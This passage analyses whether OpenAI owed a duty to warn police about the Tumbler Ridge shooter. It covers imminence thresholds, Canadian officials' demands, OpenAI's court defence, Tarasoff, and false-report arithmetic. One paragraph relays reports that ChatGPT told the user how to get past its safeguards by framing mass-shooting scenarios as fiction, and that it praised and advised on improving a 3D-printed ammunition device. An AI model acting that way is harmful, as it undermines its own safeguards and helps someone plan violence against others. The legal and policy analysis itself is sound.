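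In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether some employees wanted to call the police. Some probably did. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) describes an internal debate about it, and the province's suit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. But a debate among staff is weaker evidence against OpenAI than executives rejecting a clear recommendation from trained investigators. Internal messages would probably show which of these happened.

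Altman has apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police to the account it banned. He did not concede in the apology that the law required OpenAI to alert them.

### What counted as an imminent risk

In 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. If a user signaled an intention to hurt someone, human moderators examined the chat, and OpenAI might contact the police if they found an imminent threat (CADE, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*).

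The requirement that a threat be imminent may explain the decision. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so OpenAI could have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent and still have missed a real danger. A test of imminence is poorly suited to long-range plans. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reports that an earlier claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court, on behalf of 12-year-old Maya Gebala, who was badly injured, alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of "long-range planning of a mass casualty event".

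American privacy law may have influenced this wording. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications services can disclose, but it lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A cautious company might therefore wait for signs of an emergency. But it isn't clear that the Act covers chatbots, and OpenAI later failed to persuade a judge that it applies to ChatGPT.

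O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible". Reviewers now recognize that a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. In April 2026 OpenAI still described its threshold as an "imminent and credible risk", but it accepted a wider range of evidence of such a risk. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

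O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in place by then, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence under them, and might have reported Van Rootselaar while she was still planning. The letter doesn't give a date for the new criteria or mention any such recheck.

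The date could also affect the lawsuits. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements a company made after an injury, but that rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury.

### What Canadian officials asked for

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). This would catch dangerous users whom the old threshold had missed, but reviewers would also reread the conversations of many people whom the company had already decided not to report.

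Other officials wanted binding rules. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach. The B.C. government called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds". Owen and Hayes, who work on media and technology policy at McGill University, proposed bringing chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. None of these steps by itself required OpenAI to report anyone.

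In response, OpenAI voluntarily promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It also agreed to work with the government on transparency about its police referrals.

Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency instead of police reporting. Publishing the number of referrals, and how many involved a real threat, would help show whether the threshold was sensible, but it would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks cases like this show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

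Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a threat to be imminent before a hosting service must report it. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, similar conversations by a European user might have triggered this duty, even on the facts as OpenAI described them.

### OpenAI's defense in court

OpenAI first argued that California was the wrong place for these cases, filing dozens of motions to dismiss on this ground in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It said that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, and that the province's courts are best placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools. The province itself has chosen to sue in California, which weakens this argument. The choice of court still matters because a court in British Columbia would not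 have to follow California decisions on the duty to warn.

In December OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. The company denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting Van Rootselaar's conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested that she seek professional help more than 500 times.

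These figures count against the claim that ChatGPT simply helped her plan a murder. But 1,800 refusals are a very strong sign that something was wrong with an account. At least some probably occurred on the second account, since OpenAI says she complained about updates made in the fall of 2025, after the ban. Refusals and flags can come from different systems, so the refusals don't prove that OpenAI's staff knew about her. They do suggest that OpenAI could have found the second account without knowing her name, by looking for users whose requests ChatGPT refused unusually often.

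According to OpenAI, she then wrote that she would use another company's model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. This supports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT did not cause the attack. It also shows the limits of any measure that only one provider takes.

*Mother Jones*, an American magazine, published some of the conversations in the fall. According to CP24, the magazine reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. In an earlier article, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI is accountable for what its model wrote as well as for failing to warn anyone.

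On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered documents released on December 8 with narrow redactions, but withheld the complete logs while the two sides negotiate over details such as weapons instructions. In that order, she did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police or where a trial should take place.

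### The duty to warn

The leading American case on the duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians wanted him confined, so they notified the campus police. The police decided that he was rational and released him. He killed Tarasoff about two months after telling his therapist, and nobody had warned her or her family.

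In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or "should determine", that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). California later made the rule a statute, which lets therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to warn without requiring it, and four that recognize no such duty.

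OpenAI would have a similar duty only if it had a special relationship with the user, because American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. OpenAI's relationship with most users is much weaker than a therapist's with a patient. A therapist examines the patient and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, most of whose conversations no employee reads. This argument is less persuasive once staff have read a particular user's conversations to decide whether to call the police, because they are then doing something close to a therapist's assessment of danger, though without meeting the user.

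The Gebala family claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that risked making users psychologically dependent on it. If that is true, it would also make the relationship closer, as would evidence that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT for emotional support.

Lior argues that the duty might be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because they owe their users less confidentiality and a report is therefore less of a betrayal. But weaker confidentiality also helps OpenAI, because it suggests that the company doesn't have the kind of relationship with its users from which *Tarasoff* derived the duty.

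The plaintiffs' biggest obstacle is probably the requirement of an identifiable victim. Poddar's target was a particular woman, whom his therapists could have warned. The plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar's conversations threatened "real people", but that doesn't establish that she named anyone or mentioned the school before the June 2025 ban. Later conversations on the second account can't show what reviewers knew in June.

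Courts have disagreed about how strict this requirement should be. Lior notes that some ask whether the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer connection between the danger and the victim. If Van Rootselaar had described attacking her old school, a court might treat its students as an identifiable group. A practical argument for relaxing the requirement is that the police can investigate a suspect without a victim's name.

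Another lawsuit fits *Tarasoff* better on this point. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman using the name Jane Doe says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats. She alleges the company had earlier flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it as a result. If his chats named her, OpenAI could have identified at least one person to warn.

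The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI recognized, or should have recognized, a serious danger. *Tarasoff* doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so OpenAI's reason for not calling the police would not fully answer the claim. If the investigators concluded that the threat was credible, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had recognized the danger, whatever its executives then decided. If the investigators were divided, the plaintiffs would need to show that a careful reviewer would have recognized it. That standard is hard to define because people who review chatbot conversations don't yet have the settled professional standards that therapists have.

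Even then, plaintiffs claiming negligence would have to prove that a warning would have prevented the shooting. They would need to show what the RCMP would have done in June 2025 and why that would have stopped an attack the following February. The province says the shooting would not have happened if OpenAI had told the RCMP, but in *Tarasoff* the police heard about the threat and let Poddar go.

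### False reports and innocent users

Predicting violence is difficult even for trained psychotherapists who know their patients. Lior doubts that companies' reviewers can be expected to do it well. Violent talk is also common online, and a person who uses it may be writing a crime novel, discussing the news, or angry without intending to act.

Suppose a hypothetical service has 500 million users, 200 of whom are planning serious attacks. The company correctly reports 90% of those 200, but also wrongly reports one in every 100,000 harmless users, a false-positive rate a thousand times lower than in the earlier phishing example. The police would receive 180 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 3.5% of the reports would be correct.

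That is poor precision for a ban, but it might be acceptable for a police inquiry if the inquiry is brief and lives are at stake. If one correct report in ten prevented an attack, the company would help prevent 18 attacks, with nearly 280 false reports for each attack prevented. A visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. People could reasonably disagree about whether preventing those attacks would justify the false reports, and the answer would change if each report only led to a quick check of police records.

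The best reply to the objection is that a duty need not cover every violent message. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because classifiers flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them. A duty limited to such cases would apply to a small fraction of users. OpenAI already reports some of them to the police, so it has accepted that reporting is worthwhile even if some reports are false.

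A legal duty would still change the company's incentives. If a company can lose a lawsuit for staying silent but faces little risk for making a false report, its reviewers will probably refer doubtful cases too. Laws in 17 states avoid this problem for therapists by allowing disclosure without requiring it. But permission alone would change little for OpenAI, because its privacy policy already allows it to share information to protect the public.

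### Would a duty discourage monitoring?

A duty based on what a company knows could encourage it to learn less. Lior acknowledges this danger and expects courts to reject willful blindness, given the evidence that serious harm already happens. But a company that reviews very few conversations may never suspect any user strongly enough to meet the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness.

The *Tarasoff* standard could go further because it includes dangers that a therapist "should determine". If courts applied this part to AI providers, a company could not escape the duty simply by reviewing less. But it would have a reason to monitor more, and Lior also warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to surveil users and allow governments to misuse what they collect. The scope of the duty, whether it covers only dangers a company recognizes or also those it should have recognized, therefore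 largely determines whether it encourages too little monitoring or too much.

*Gavalas v. Google* could test what a provider should recognize. Jonathan Gavalas's father says Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If no employee read the flagged conversations, Google could deny that it recognized the danger. The father could answer that so many flags should have led someone to read the conversations.

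OpenAI makes a stronger claim of ignorance in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI's request to dismiss her suit says the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into the company over the shooting.

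OpenAI can't make the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, because it flagged and reviewed Van Rootselaar's first account months before the attack, so it has to argue that what it saw was not serious enough or that the law did not require it to act. If courts held OpenAI liable only when its staff had read the conversations, as they had for Tumbler Ridge but not for Florida State, companies could reduce their legal risk by reviewing fewer accounts. A court could prevent this by asking whether a careful provider would have noticed the Florida gunman's conversations, but it would then have to decide how closely such a provider should monitor everyone else.
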